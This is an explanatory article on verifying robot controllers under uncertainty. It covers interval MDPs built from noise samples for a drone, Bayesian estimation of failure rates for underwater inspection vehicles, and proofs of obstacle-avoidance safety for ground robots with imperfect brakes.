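The drone has 64 steps to reach a box-shaped goal about 27 units away without touching an obstacle. Badings and colleagues divide the space of positions and velocities into 25,515 box-shaped regions, each of which becomes a state of an MDP. One extra state covers everything outside the mapped space, and entering it counts as failure.

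Each action aims at the centre of one region. A single acceleration can't set both position and velocity, so the team plans two steps at a time. In still air, accelerations u₁ and u₂ take the drone to position p + 2v + 1.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ and velocity v + u₁ + u₂. A drone hovering at 0 uses u₁ = 2 and u₂ = −2 to end up hovering at position 2, while a drone hovering at 0.5 uses 1.5 and −1.5. An action is available in a region only if the drone can reach the target in this way from every point in that region. On average, each region has about 48 available actions.

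After any action, the drone's state is the target plus the noise, wherever in the region it started. All points of a region therefore have exactly the same transition probabilities. The corridor robot's pairs of regions lacked this property, because its exact heading still mattered. Since the noise is added to the target, the software can use the same noise samples for every action, shifting them to the action's target and counting how many land in each region.

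This works only if the controller knows the drone's state, mass and other physical parameters exactly. The noise must also have the same distribution for every command, which rules out the velocity motion model, where errors grow with speed. The number of regions also grows quickly as they get smaller, and halving their width in all six dimensions would multiply it by 64.

### From samples to ranges

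An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability and represents every MDP whose probabilities fall within those ranges. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains that the lower limits for an action must add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1, or no distribution would fit. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the wider class of robust MDPs, which also allow other sets of possible distributions.

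Hoeffding's inequality is a simple way to get a range. If k of N independent trials succeed, then with confidence of at least 1 − β the true success probability lies within ε of k/N, where

ε = √(ln(2/β) / 2N).

Suppose a move succeeds in 95 of 100 trials and the engineer wants 99 per cent confidence, so β = 0.01. Then ε = 0.163, and the range for the move's success probability is 0.787 to 1. A task that needs five such moves in a row has a guaranteed success probability of 0.787⁵ = 0.30, whereas the point estimate gives 0.95⁵ = 0.77. With 10,000 trials and the same success rate, ε falls to 0.016 and the guaranteed probability rises to 0.71.

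The five moves here share one unknown probability, so a single range covers them. If the moves were different, each with its own 100 trials, the chance that at least one range is wrong could reach 5 per cent. Restoring 99 per cent confidence would require β = 0.002 for each range, which lowers the guarantee to 0.26.

Hoeffding's inequality gives an unnecessarily wide range for probabilities near 0 or 1. Badings and colleagues derive a different range from the scenario approach, a theory of optimisation with random samples. Its lower limit is the success probability at which five or fewer failures in 100 trials would occur with probability β/(2N). The older Clopper–Pearson range uses β/2 instead, which raises this limit. The smaller value, β/(2N), comes from a proof that makes N statements hold at once, but Clopper–Pearson is valid for any region fixed before sampling.

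| Method, 95 successes in 100 trials | Lower limit for one move | Five moves in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Clopper–Pearson, 99% | 0.865 | 0.48 |
| Scenario approach, 99% | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Hoeffding, 99% | 0.787 | 0.30 |

A better formula can therefore raise the guarantee from 0.30 to 0.48 without a single extra trial.

### A policy for the worst values

The algorithm then finds the policy with the best guaranteed result. For each action, it works out the least favourable distribution that the ranges allow. It gives every outcome its lower limit, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the worst outcome and raising each to its upper limit before moving to the next.

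Suppose a drone can take a narrow gap or a wide detour:

| Route and outcome | Chance of success afterwards | Point estimate | Range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap: on course | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gap: blown off course | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.03–0.15 | 0.14 |
| Gap: hits an obstacle | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01–0.06 | 0.06 |
| Detour: on course | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.95 |
| Detour: blown off course | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.05 |

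With the point estimates, the drone succeeds with probability 0.911 through the gap and 0.898 by the detour, so it takes the gap. In the worst case the probabilities are 0.858 and 0.895, so it takes the detour.

The algorithm repeats this calculation backwards from the last move to the first, a method called robust value iteration. Badings and colleagues added it to PRISM. According to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026), Storm now offers it too.

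If the guaranteed probability is too low, the software collects more samples and tries again. It stops if even the most favourable values in the ranges fall short of the requirement. That result rules out only controllers that aim at the chosen region centres, so a finer grid might still yield one that meets the requirement.

### What the confidence covers

The guarantee combines a probability of success, which depends on the turbulence during a flight, with a confidence, which depends on the samples collected beforehand. For a single transition, the range contains the true probability with confidence of at least 1 − β. For the whole controller, Badings and colleagues state the following: with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the samples, the controller's true probability of success is at least the computed lower bound. Here

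α = β × (number of actions) × (number of states),

because the chances of error in the separate ranges can add up. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) describes the same kind of error probability as the chance of having used a dataset that leads to an invalid controller.

In the drone experiment β was 0.01, so α comes to about 6.5 million and the theorem gives no overall confidence. A tighter formula for regular grids still puts α above 255. To get 95 per cent confidence from the general formula, the team would have needed a β of about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. Keeping the ranges equally narrow would then have taken only about 4.5 times as many samples, because β enters Hoeffding's formula through a logarithm. The 2023 article uses a β of 7.86 × 10⁻⁹ to reach 95 per cent overall confidence for a satellite that has to dock with another. It guarantees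 a success probability of 0.56, compared with 0.74 in simulation.

The way the software chooses its sample size also weakens the claim. It starts with 25 samples and doubles the number until the guarantee is high enough or the number reaches 12,800, which allows up to ten attempts. Each attempt is another chance to draw misleading samples, so an engineer should divide the permitted α among the attempts.

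The second weakness is that Badings and colleagues assume the drone never enters a region in which no sample lands. By their formula, with 3,200 samples and β = 0.01, the drone could enter such a region with a probability of up to 0.4 per cent. If the region contained an obstacle and the drone ran that risk on each of its 32 two-step moves, it would crash with probability 0.125.

*DARSY* (2026), a tool for systems with unknown dynamics, closes this gap with two independent batches of samples. It uses a small first batch to choose which regions to include, and the second to compute a Clopper–Pearson range for the chance of landing in each. It also computes an upper limit on the chance of landing anywhere else and counts that outcome as failure. Because fewer ranges have to be correct at once, each can be narrower for the same overall confidence.

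### Results for the drone

Badings and colleagues required a success probability of at least 0.75. In strong turbulence, the method guaranteed this with 3,200 or more samples. With 3,200 samples, building and solving the model took about five and a half minutes, after about a minute of preparation in the 2023 version. They ran each controller in 10,000 simulated flights and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The simulated success rate stayed above the guarantee at every sample size.

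In weak turbulence the controller took a short, narrow path between obstacles, and in strong turbulence it took a longer and safer one.

The team also built ordinary MDPs from the same regions and actions, with point estimates in place of ranges. These models predicted much higher success rates than their controllers achieved in simulation. This is partly because an algorithm that picks the highest estimate favours actions that looked good by chance, as with the corridor robot. Small samples also miss rare outcomes. With 25 samples, the model contained on average about eight possible next regions for each action in each region, and with 12,800 samples about 20. If a gust that pushes the drone into an obstacle occurs 4 per cent of the time, it is absent from 25 samples with probability 0.96²⁵ = 0.36, and a model based on point estimates then gives the action no chance of a collision. Because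 all the actions share the same samples, the model omits that gust for every action in every region.

A spacecraft docking test shows how the guarantee changes with the amount of data:

| | 25 samples | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise: guaranteed | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Normal noise: simulated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten times the variance: guaranteed | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
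| Ten times the variance: simulated | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The controller was already about as good with 25 samples as with 1,600. The extra samples mainly allowed the team to prove how good it was. In this test, a few dozen samples would have been enough for an engineer who needs only a working controller, but a regulator would have seen a guarantee of 0.44 for a spacecraft that succeeded in practically every simulated run.

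A rival technique, the particle method, plans directly on the samples without ranges. Its predicted success rate was 0.88 with normal noise and 0.40 with the stronger noise, but it achieved only 0.83 and 0.19. Its controller fixes all commands in advance and cannot react to disturbances, which helps explain the low success rates. This doesn't explain the shortfall from the predictions, because they were made for that same controller.

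With a good simulator, one could also skip the ranges and test the finished controller directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 simulated flights give its success rate to within 0.016 with 99 per cent confidence. The ranges are more useful when data come from real hardware, since collecting 3,200 noise samples is much easier than flying 10,000 complete flights.

### Assuming a bell curve

Many control methods assume Gaussian noise because it makes the calculations easier. Badings and colleagues call this a poor approximation for turbulence, but they report no drone run with a fitted Gaussian, so their experiment does not measure how much harm the assumption would have done.

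A Gaussian model of the noise can greatly underestimate the risk of a crash. Suppose the air is calm for 95 per cent of moves, with a sideways error whose standard deviation is 0.5 metres, and gusty for the other 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 metres. The overall standard deviation is 1.02 metres. A Gaussian with that standard deviation puts the chance of drifting more than 3 metres to the left at 0.0016 per move, while the true chance is 0.0113. Over 32 moves beside a wall 3 metres to the left, the Gaussian model predicts a crash with probability 0.05, while the true probability is 0.30. The model also underestimates how often the drone stays within 1 metre of its target, predicting 67 per cent of moves when the true figure is 92 per cent.

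In a test on heating a room with Gaussian noise, the team compared their sampling method with StocHy, a tool that has to know the noise distribution exactly. With 12,800 samples, the two produced similar guarantees. The sampling method did slightly better near the target temperature and slightly worse near the edge of the mapped range.

### Samples from the right wind

The theorems require independent samples from the same distribution that the drone will meet in flight, but gusts persist, so consecutive measurements are correlated. If an engineer records the wind's effect ten times a second and a typical gust lasts two seconds, 3,200 measurements contain only about 160 separate gusts. The Hoeffding range at 99 per cent confidence is ±0.03 for 3,200 independent samples but ±0.13 for 160, so an engineer who ignored the correlation would report ranges more than four times too narrow. Spacing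 the measurements further apart solves this for the samples, but the gusts in flight still persist from one move to the next, while the theorems assume independent noise at every step. The controller's simulation procedure also draws independent noise at every step, so the simulated flights could not reveal this problem.

Badings generates the drone's turbulence samples with a program, *createTurbulenceSamples.py*, rather than recording them in flight. According to the papers, the program is based on the Dryden gust model, a standard mathematical description of turbulence, so the guarantee applies to flight in Dryden turbulence. The method also accepts recorded data, but then each sample is the difference between where the drone went and where the model predicted it would go. If the engineer has the drone's mass wrong, the samples include an error that varies with the command, which violates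 the assumption that noise is the same for every action.

Conditions can also change after sampling. AIhub's *Developing safe controllers for autonomous systems under uncertainty* (2022), an article by two members of the team, notes that wind strength may vary from day to day, and the best path with it. A controller built from samples taken on a calm day would choose the narrow path, and its guarantee would not hold on a windy day. By the coupling bound from the start, if the noise distribution shifts by 0.01 in total variation, the success probability over 32 moves can fall by up to 1 − 0.99³² = 0.275, which would reduce a guarantee of 0.75 to 0.475. The 2023 article acknowledges that a fixed distribution may be a questionable assumption, but does not establish how much of the guarantee survives a bounded change. The drone's controller never revises its ranges in flight, whereas Bayesian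 methods can update such ranges as data arrive.

### When every range is at its worst

An interval MDP lets each action in each state have its own worst case, independently of the others. This is unrealistic for the drone, because all the transition probabilities come from the same wind.

Suppose gusts push the drone sideways in 10 per cent of moves, and the samples show only that they push it left in between 2 and 8 per cent of moves. The other gusts push it right. The drone passes an obstacle on its left and then one on its right, and any gust towards an obstacle causes a crash. If gusts push it left in 8 per cent of moves, they push it right in only 2 per cent, so the lowest possible chance of passing both obstacles is 0.92 × 0.98 = 0.902. The interval MDP allows 8 per cent to the left at the first obstacle and 8 per cent to the right at the second, which lowers the chance to 0.92² = 0.846.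 After 16 such pairs, the lowest chances of avoiding a crash are 0.19 and 0.07 respectively.

The lower figure is still a valid guarantee, but an engineer who relies on it may reject a good design or collect more samples than the task needs. Parker (2025), in *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty*, describes the independence assumption as a trade-off between tractable computation and accurate modelling. He gives the example of an underwater vehicle in unknown ocean currents, where the same current affects many transitions.

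### Tighter models and unknown dynamics

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) reduces this pessimism by adding constraints. Separate ranges allow behaviour that the real system cannot produce, so the method also bounds the probability of landing in a group of regions. In one example, two neighbouring regions must together have a probability of at least 1/5, which rules out distributions that give both very little. These constraints apply within a single action, so the model still allows a different wind at each obstacle.

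*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) aims to build interval models from data for systems whose uncertainty splits into separate factors. The drone model is a natural candidate because a command along one axis does not affect the other two.

Other work drops the requirement that the engineer know the drone's physics. Badings (2025), in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, extends the method to systems whose parameters are known only to lie within a set, and also tests it on a drone. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis* goes further and assumes the dynamics are unknown. It criticises earlier methods for relying on direct samples of the noise. Getting such samples is unrealistic when the dynamics are unknown, because nobody can separate the noise from the motion without knowing what the motion should have been.

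*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares two ways of building the model. Under the first method's assumptions, enough sampled trajectories ensure that each transition is either impossible or has a probability with a lower limit above zero. The second method, which uses a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can change between nearby states, is more cautious and can include transitions that never appear in the data, with zero as their lower limit. The difference matters for tasks without a deadline. If the robot keeps trying, a transition with a fixed positive probability will eventually happen, but one whose probability may be zero might never happen.

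## Underwater inspection vehicles that learn their failure rates in service

An underwater vehicle may work out of contact with its operators, in water that nobody could sample beforehand, so it has more reason than the drone to revise its failure rates as it goes. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) proposes doing this with Bayesian inference. The engineer starts with a prior, which describes what they believe about an unknown rate before any data arrive. The vehicle combines the prior with its own observations to get a posterior, then recomputes its chance of completing the mission.

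### A vehicle that searches for valves

The example comes from PANDORA, a European project on underwater robots that keep working under great uncertainty. The vehicle carries electric manipulators, stereo cameras, and a tool with its own camera and force sensors. It must find a valve panel at one of several locations and turn the handles to a required setting. Muddy water, strong currents or a blocked valve can prevent this.

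Zhao and colleagues model one valve operation as a Markov chain with six states in three layers. The top layer contains the states of normal operation, such as searching for the panel. The middle layer contains unsafe states, such as poor visibility in muddy water, from which the vehicle either recovers or fails. The bottom layer contains failures, including catastrophic ones. An engineer can take the top layer from the model used for planning and the other two from a conventional safety analysis.

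While searching, the vehicle chooses at random between speed 1 and speed 2. Its software sets the probability of each choice, so the vehicle only has to learn what tends to happen at each speed.

Before the mission, PRISM solves the model with letters in place of the unknown probabilities. For example, if a is the overall chance per step of finding the panel and b is the chance of entering muddy water, the vehicle finds the panel before it next enters muddy water with probability a/(a + b). This probability rises with a and falls with b, so it is lowest when a is at its lowest and b is at its highest. During the mission, the onboard computer only has to insert the latest values into the formula, which takes far less time and power than a full analysis.

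### Failures that have never happened

If a vehicle has completed 30 missions without a failure, its observed failure rate is 0, but it could still fail. Under a uniform prior, every failure rate x between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before the first mission. A vehicle with rate x survives 30 missions with probability (1 − x)³⁰, so the posterior is proportional to (1 − x)³⁰, and its mean is 1/32, or about 0.031. The evidence is still weak, since a vehicle with a failure rate of 0.095 would complete 30 missions without failure one time in twenty.

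With so little data, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. More data on catastrophic failures will rarely help, because a team that sees one will normally redesign the vehicle, which makes the old record obsolete. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, a method developed for safety-critical software. The engineer states only a confidence θ that catastrophic failure from a given unsafe state is impossible. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one with the highest expected failure probability.

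The worst prior puts all the remaining belief, 1 − θ, on a single failure probability q. After n steps without failure, a large q has become implausible and a small q adds little to the average, so the worst value lies near 1/(n + 1). This gives the bound

expected failure probability ≤ (1 − θ)/(θ(n + 1)) × (n/(n + 1))ⁿ.

For 30 trials, the bound is 0.0013 with θ = 0.9 and 0.012 with θ = 0.5. The first is 23 times lower than the 1/32 given by a uniform prior. The method is therefore conservative only given the engineer's stated confidence, which 30 trials can hardly test.

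The bound also keeps falling towards zero as failure-free steps accumulate. If the true failure probability is 0.00001 and θ is 0.9, the bound drops below the true probability after about 4,100 such steps. Such a vehicle has a 96 per cent chance of completing 4,100 steps without a failure, so the estimate would usually end up too low.

### Failures that recur

For ordinary events, such as losing visibility, the vehicle can collect data. A prior for such an event can be written as a best guess y₀ and a weight n₀, the number of imaginary earlier trials that the guess is worth. After k events in n trials, the expected rate is

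(n₀y₀ + k)/(n₀ + n).

An engineer with no good guess at the failure rate can use a set of priors. Walley's *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996) introduced a model that fixes the total weight and allows every guess between 0 and 1. Lecture slides from NC State University (2022) call this set "almost vacuous". With 3 failures in 30 missions and a total weight of 2, the lowest expected rate is (0 + 3)/32 = 3/32 and the highest is (2 + 3)/32 = 5/32. The uniform prior gives 4/32, midway between them.

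The estimate varies from 0.094 to 0.156 depending on the prior guess. That range doesn't include sampling error, which is much larger here. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 3 failures in 30 is about 0.02 to 0.27.

Zhao and colleagues let both the guess and the weight vary within ranges. The lower limit of the result uses the lowest guess, with the highest weight if the observed rate is at or above that guess and the lowest weight otherwise. The upper limit uses the highest guess, with the highest weight if the observed rate is at or below it and the lowest weight otherwise. In their test, the vehicle found the panel in 85 of 1,566 steps at speed 1. The prior guess was 0.01 to 0.1, worth 100 to 300 steps, so the limits are

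(300 × 0.01 + 85)/1,866 = 0.047 and (300 × 0.1 + 85)/1,866 = 0.062.

### Fifty simulated missions

The paper's abstract refers to data from a real-world deployment, but Zhao and colleagues generated all 50 missions in PRISM's simulator, using probabilities informed by PANDORA. The advantage of simulation is that the true values are known:

| Event in one step | True value | Prior | After 49 missions |
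|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the panel, speed 1 | 0.05 | 0.01–0.1 | 0.047–0.062 |
| Enters muddy water, speed 1 | 0.2 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.18–0.24 |
| Recovers from poor visibility | 0.3 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.27–0.33 |
| A rare non-catastrophic event, labelled y | 0.001 | 0.001–0.01 | 0.0014–0.0032 |
| Catastrophic failure from an unsafe state | 0.00001 | 90% confidence that it is 0 | at most 0.000032 |

The range for y excludes the true value. The published limits correspond to about two occurrences in some 1,300 steps, against an expected 1.3, and a difference of that size is common by chance. The width of a range mainly reflects disagreement among the priors, although Zhao and colleagues write that it measures the estimation error. Unlike the drone's ranges, these have no stated confidence of containing the true value.

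PRISM used these estimates to calculate a probability of 0.857 to 0.961 that the vehicle would complete its next mission and a probability of 0.0008 to 0.0016 that it would fail catastrophically.

The vehicle updated its estimates at each of the 522 steps in the fiftieth mission. The ranges for success and catastrophic failure widened over the first 100 steps, partly because the vehicle had not found the panel at speed 1. It found the panel at step 101, and the ranges narrowed. The estimated chance of success also jumped whenever the vehicle was at the panel, because the remaining task was shorter. If a requirement no longer holds, the onboard verifier can prompt the vehicle to abort or restart, although the paper doesn't develop that response.

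### Cleaning the chains of a wind farm

Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues extended the method in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023; journal version 2024), which describes a vehicle that inspects the chains anchoring floating wind turbines. If marine growth hides a chain, the vehicle can clear the growth with a high-pressure water jet. Poor visibility and moving water make the jet unreliable, and each attempt either cleans the chain, fails, or causes catastrophic damage to the vehicle or the chain. After a failed attempt, the vehicle can try again or skip the chain.

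This model is a continuous-time Markov chain, which uses rates per unit of time instead of probabilities per step. The estimate for failed attempts, which recur, has the same form as before. If a prior rate λ₀ is given the weight of t₀ units of observation time and n failures occur in time t, the expected rate is (t₀λ₀ + n)/(t₀ + t). Both λ₀ and t₀ are given as ranges.

Damage and successful cleaning each happen at most once per mission or chain, so the team treats both as singular events. The engineer now divides the possible rates into bands and states a confidence for each, rather than claiming that damage may be impossible. In the experiment, the engineer was about 88 per cent confident that the damage rate was below roughly 10⁻⁸ and 10 per cent confident that it lay between there and roughly 10⁻⁷, leaving 2 per cent for higher rates. Given the time that has passed without the event,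 the method finds the lowest and highest expected rates over all priors that fit these statements.

The upper estimate of the damage rate now stops falling at about the top of the lowest band, however long the vehicle works without damage, whereas the 2018 estimator falls towards zero. Early in a mission, however, the upper estimate depends almost entirely on the unassigned 2 per cent. After 100 time units of cleaning without damage, the team's formula gives an upper rate of about 0.00008, hundreds of times higher than 10⁻⁷.

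Before each attempt, the vehicle uses PRISM-PSY, a model checker for rates given as ranges, to compare plans for cleaning or skipping each remaining chain. A plan must keep the probability of catastrophic failure at or below 5 per cent and the expected consumption within the energy left in the battery. Among the plans that pass, the vehicle picks one that cleans the most chains.

In a simulated mission with six chains, all eight plans for cleaning the third chain met the requirements at first. The vehicle tried the most ambitious plan and failed. Seven plans then met the requirements, and only five did after a second failure. The third attempt succeeded. In another test, the range for mission safety widened after every failed attempt. Before the fourth attempt, no plan met the requirements, so the vehicle skipped the chain.

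Each failure lowers the computed safety even though no damage has occurred. Time spent without success lowers the estimated cleaning rate, so the model predicts more time at the chain and more exposure to damage. With the lowest of the team's prior settings, the lower limit on the cleaning rate falls from 0.107 before any attempt to about 0.0009 after ten time units without success. At a damage rate of 0.00008, this raises the probability that a vehicle that keeps trying would cause damage before it succeeds from 0.0008 to 0.08. The lower limit now in effect reflects the possibility that the chain may be impossible to clean, much as a robot's estimate might reflect the possibility that a door is locked after several failed pushes.

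Almost all the computing time went to PRISM-PSY. The number of plans doubles with each additional chain, so the first chain took longest. The article includes no comparison with a vehicle that keeps its original estimates, so the simulation shows how the method makes decisions but not how much it improves them.

### When the data contradict the prior

Averaging a prior with data can hide a serious disagreement between them. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) shows that data that strongly conflict with a single prior can produce a posterior just as narrow as data that agree with it, giving "a false sense of certainty". A set of priors with a fixed weight has the same fault, because the width of its result depends only on the number of trials, as Walter and Coolen (2016) show in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*. In the example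 with total weight 2, the width is 2/32 whether 3 of 30 missions fail or all 30 do.

Allowing a range of weights fixes this. Suppose engineers guess a failure rate between 0.05 and 0.15:

| Data | Prior weight 50 | Prior weight 10 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 30 | 0.069–0.131 | 0.069–0.131 |
| 15 failures in 30 | 0.219–0.281 | 0.219–0.413 |

With 15 failures, the second range is three times as wide as the first and wider than the original guess. The second range still excludes the observed rate of 0.5, so engineers should treat the widening as a warning and not expect the range to include the new rate.

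Zhao and colleagues (2018) suggest using this alarm to detect when a vehicle is wrong about its own state. If a sensor fails to detect muddy water, the vehicle continues to search at normal speed and neither finds the panel nor registers poor visibility. Several estimates then conflict with their priors at once. But bad luck can also set off the alarm. At speed 1, a vehicle with a 0.05 chance of finding the panel per step will fail to find it in 40 steps about one time in eight.

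### Wear and sudden faults

All these estimators assume that the true rate is constant. Suppose an action fails 20 times in 1,000 uses, and then damage to a thruster raises the action's failure rate from 0.02 to 0.2. After another 100 uses and 20 more failures, the overall rate is 40/1,100 = 0.036, less than a fifth of the current rate.

Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking*, detect jumps in a failure rate by checking whether its estimated range has widened. This check takes very little computation. If the range has widened, a slower analysis tries to find when the rate changed and calculates new priors for the estimator.

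Gradual wear has no such moment. If a failure rate rises steadily from 0.02 to 0.10 over 1,000 uses, the average over the full record is about 0.06 when the current rate is 0.10. Giving old data less weight reduces this lag but increases sampling error. This is a particular problem for catastrophic failures, where the evidence is a long failure-free record. Under the 2018 formula, discarding nine tenths of that record raises the bound about tenfold. A related problem is that adaptive systems often react only after they have violated a requirement. *PRESTO* (Fang, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) uses parametric model checking to predict the violation in advance.

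### Different waters and different vehicles

Pooling missions gives more data, but it can also hide the conditions that cause failure. The 3 failures in 30 missions might divide like this:

| Missions | Failures | Expected rate, total prior weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in clear water | 0 | 0–0.09 |
| 10 in muddy water | 3 | 0.25–0.42 |
| All 30 together | 3 | 0.09–0.16 |

If the next mission is in muddy water, the pooled range is far too optimistic. The layered model avoids part of the problem by treating poor visibility as a separate state. Data on what happens in mud can then come from several sites, while the chance of entering mud is estimated separately for each site. This works only if mud affects the vehicle similarly at all of them.

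Brito and Griffiths (2016) treat the risk of losing a vehicle as a combination of its reliability and its environment in *A Bayesian approach for predicting risk of autonomous underwater vehicle loss*. They think analysis alone cannot determine this risk, so they include formal expert judgement. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) also collected such judgements systematically in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, and these could supply the priors that Zhao's estimators need. Another question is whether to pool data across vehicles. Griffiths and Trembanis report that critics objected to reliability statistics for the research vehicle Autosub2 because they came from only one machine. They reply that a thorough fault history of a single vehicle has value, which seems right if the aim is to predict that vehicle's failures.

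Results from 2026 suggest that even one vehicle's record may not survive a software update. *AquaWAM* (2026) compares two learned control models, AquaWAM and U0, on tasks such as driving to a charging station, with 20 trials per condition:

| Condition | U0 succeeds | AquaWAM succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Thruster 3 at half power | 3 | 18 |
| Thruster 1 at half power | 4 | 13 |
| Thruster 1 off | 1 | 4 |

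Success depends on which thruster has weakened, how badly, and which software controls the vehicle, so a failure rate learned with U0 would be a poor prior for AquaWAM.

### Tests since the wind-farm study

Neither version of Zhao's method seems to have a published sea trial. The project's own page, *Robust Bayesian Verification*, illustrates it only with the wind-farm case study. The closest recent hardware work is on diagnosing faults. *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports experiments in a 6.3-metre-long laboratory tank, including one in which a remotely operated vehicle lost a thruster completely. Such diagnosis could show when an estimator should stop relying on old data. However, the tank had position markers on its floor and lacked the currents and poor visibility that make the wind-farm mission uncertain.

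Zhao's estimators learn the transitions out of each state separately, but the survey *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026) argues that underwater failures rarely stay in one part of the system. An incorrect estimate of the surroundings can distort the plan, which then pushes the controller into unstable motion. The estimators also assume that the vehicle's current state is known. Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime*. They learn hidden Markov models with ranges in place of exact probabilities, and a monitor infers the state from indirect observations. Such a model could represent a vehicle in muddy water whose sensor reading indicates clear water.

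## A ground robot proved safe with imperfect brakes and steering

An engineer can also describe actuation noise without probabilities, by stating the worst that the hardware can do. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) did this for the brakes of a wheeled robot in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. They assume that the brakes always deliver at least a fixed fraction of the commanded force, and prove that the robot never hits anything while it is moving. The proof covers every sequence of brake errors within that bound, whether the errors are independent or persist, as they would on a wet floor, so the mistake made at the locked door can't occur here.

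### Continuous motion with periodic decisions

The robot's software makes a decision every fraction of a second, and between decisions the robot moves continuously. A system that mixes the two is called a hybrid system. Mitsch and colleagues write theirs as a short program that repeats any number of times:

1. The obstacle picks any velocity up to a maximum speed V.
2. The robot brakes with full force, stays put if it has already stopped, or picks a new curve and accelerates. It may accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is further away than a safe distance.
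3. Both move for at most T seconds, following differential equations for position, speed and heading.

The program does not specify which curve the robot picks or when it brakes, so the proof applies to any navigation software that maintains the safe distance, including software that nobody has verified.

They prove passive safety, which means that whenever the robot is moving, its distance to every obstacle is greater than zero. The property still allows someone to walk into a stopped robot, since no robot can prevent that. A stricter version, passive friendly safety, requires the robot to stop early enough for the obstacle to brake as well. For an obstacle that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts within half a second and brakes at 1 m/s², this adds a metre to the safe distance.

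The program can repeat forever, so nobody can check its runs one by one. The proof instead uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after each pass through the program. Here the invariant is that a moving robot has enough room to stop before the obstacle could reach it. Mitsch and colleagues supplied the invariants, and the theorem prover KeYmaera checked the proof and carried out 85 per cent of the steps automatically.

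### The safe distance, step by step

An example robot drives at v = 2 m/s. It can brake at b = 2 m/s², accelerate at A = 1 m/s², and reconsider its decision every T = 0.1 seconds.

With perfect brakes, the robot takes v/b = 1 second to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so its braking distance is v²/(2b) = 1.00 metre.

In the worst case, the robot has just decided to accelerate and can't change its mind for T seconds. It covers vT + AT²/2 = 0.205 metres in that time and reaches 2.1 metres per second, from which it needs 2.1²/4 = 1.10 metres to stop. The total is 1.31 metres. In symbols, the braking distance from the higher speed is (v + AT)²/(2b), which equals v²/(2b) + (A/b)(AT²/2 + vT). Adding the distance covered during the reaction time gives

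v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + vT).

That distance is enough for a wall. An obstacle approaching at V = 1 metre per second keeps moving until the robot has stopped, which takes T + (v + AT)/b = 1.15 seconds. It covers 1.15 metres in that time, so the robot needs 2.46 metres in total.

Now let the brakes be imperfect. In the model, the actual acceleration or braking is the commanded value multiplied by a factor between D and 1, and the factor can change at every decision. The weakest braking is then bD instead of b. With D = 0.8, the braking distance grows from 1.00 metre to 2²/(2 × 2 × 0.8) = 1.25 metres. The full condition for accelerating is

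distance > v²/(2bD) + Vv/(bD) + (A/(bD) + 1)(AT²/2 + T(v + V)).

| Part of the condition | What it allows for | D = 1 | D = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v²/(2bD) | The robot brakes from its present speed | 1.00 m | 1.25 m |
| Vv/(bD) | The obstacle approaches meanwhile | 1.00 m | 1.25 m |
| AT²/2 + T(v + V) | Both move during the reaction time | 0.31 m | 0.31 m |
| The same, times A/(bD) | The robot must also lose the speed it gained while reacting | 0.15 m | 0.19 m |
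| Total | | 2.46 m | 3.00 m |

D reduces the braking but not the acceleration A, because the robot might speed up on a dry floor and then have to brake on a slippery one.

Mitsch and colleagues simplify the arithmetic by measuring distance as the larger of the separations along two fixed axes. An obstacle on the diagonal therefore has to be √2 times as far away as one on an axis, or 4.24 metres instead of 3.00.

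Copying such a condition by hand is risky. A summary table in the article squares the factor (A/(bD) + 1), which would only make the robot more cautious than necessary. A more dangerous error appears in another table, which lists a safe distance of 0.61 metres for a robot and an obstacle that both move at 1 metre per second, with A and b at 1 m/s² and T at 0.05 seconds. The proved condition requires 1.70 metres in that case, and 0.61 metres is the distance for a stationary obstacle.

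### Errors that a braking fraction does not describe

Because D multiplies the command, a command of zero always produces zero acceleration. The velocity motion model had the same limitation. A parked robot that rolls down a ramp is therefore outside the model. A robot that accelerates downhill faster than A is also outside it, unless the engineer chooses a larger A.

The model also assumes that the robot follows its chosen curve exactly. The safe distance barely depends on this assumption, since a robot can't end up further from its starting point than the length of its path, whichever way it turns. Mitsch and colleagues prove a less cautious condition that measures the obstacle's distance from the curve. This condition allows a robot to circle tightly near an obstacle, but a steering error could then cause a collision.

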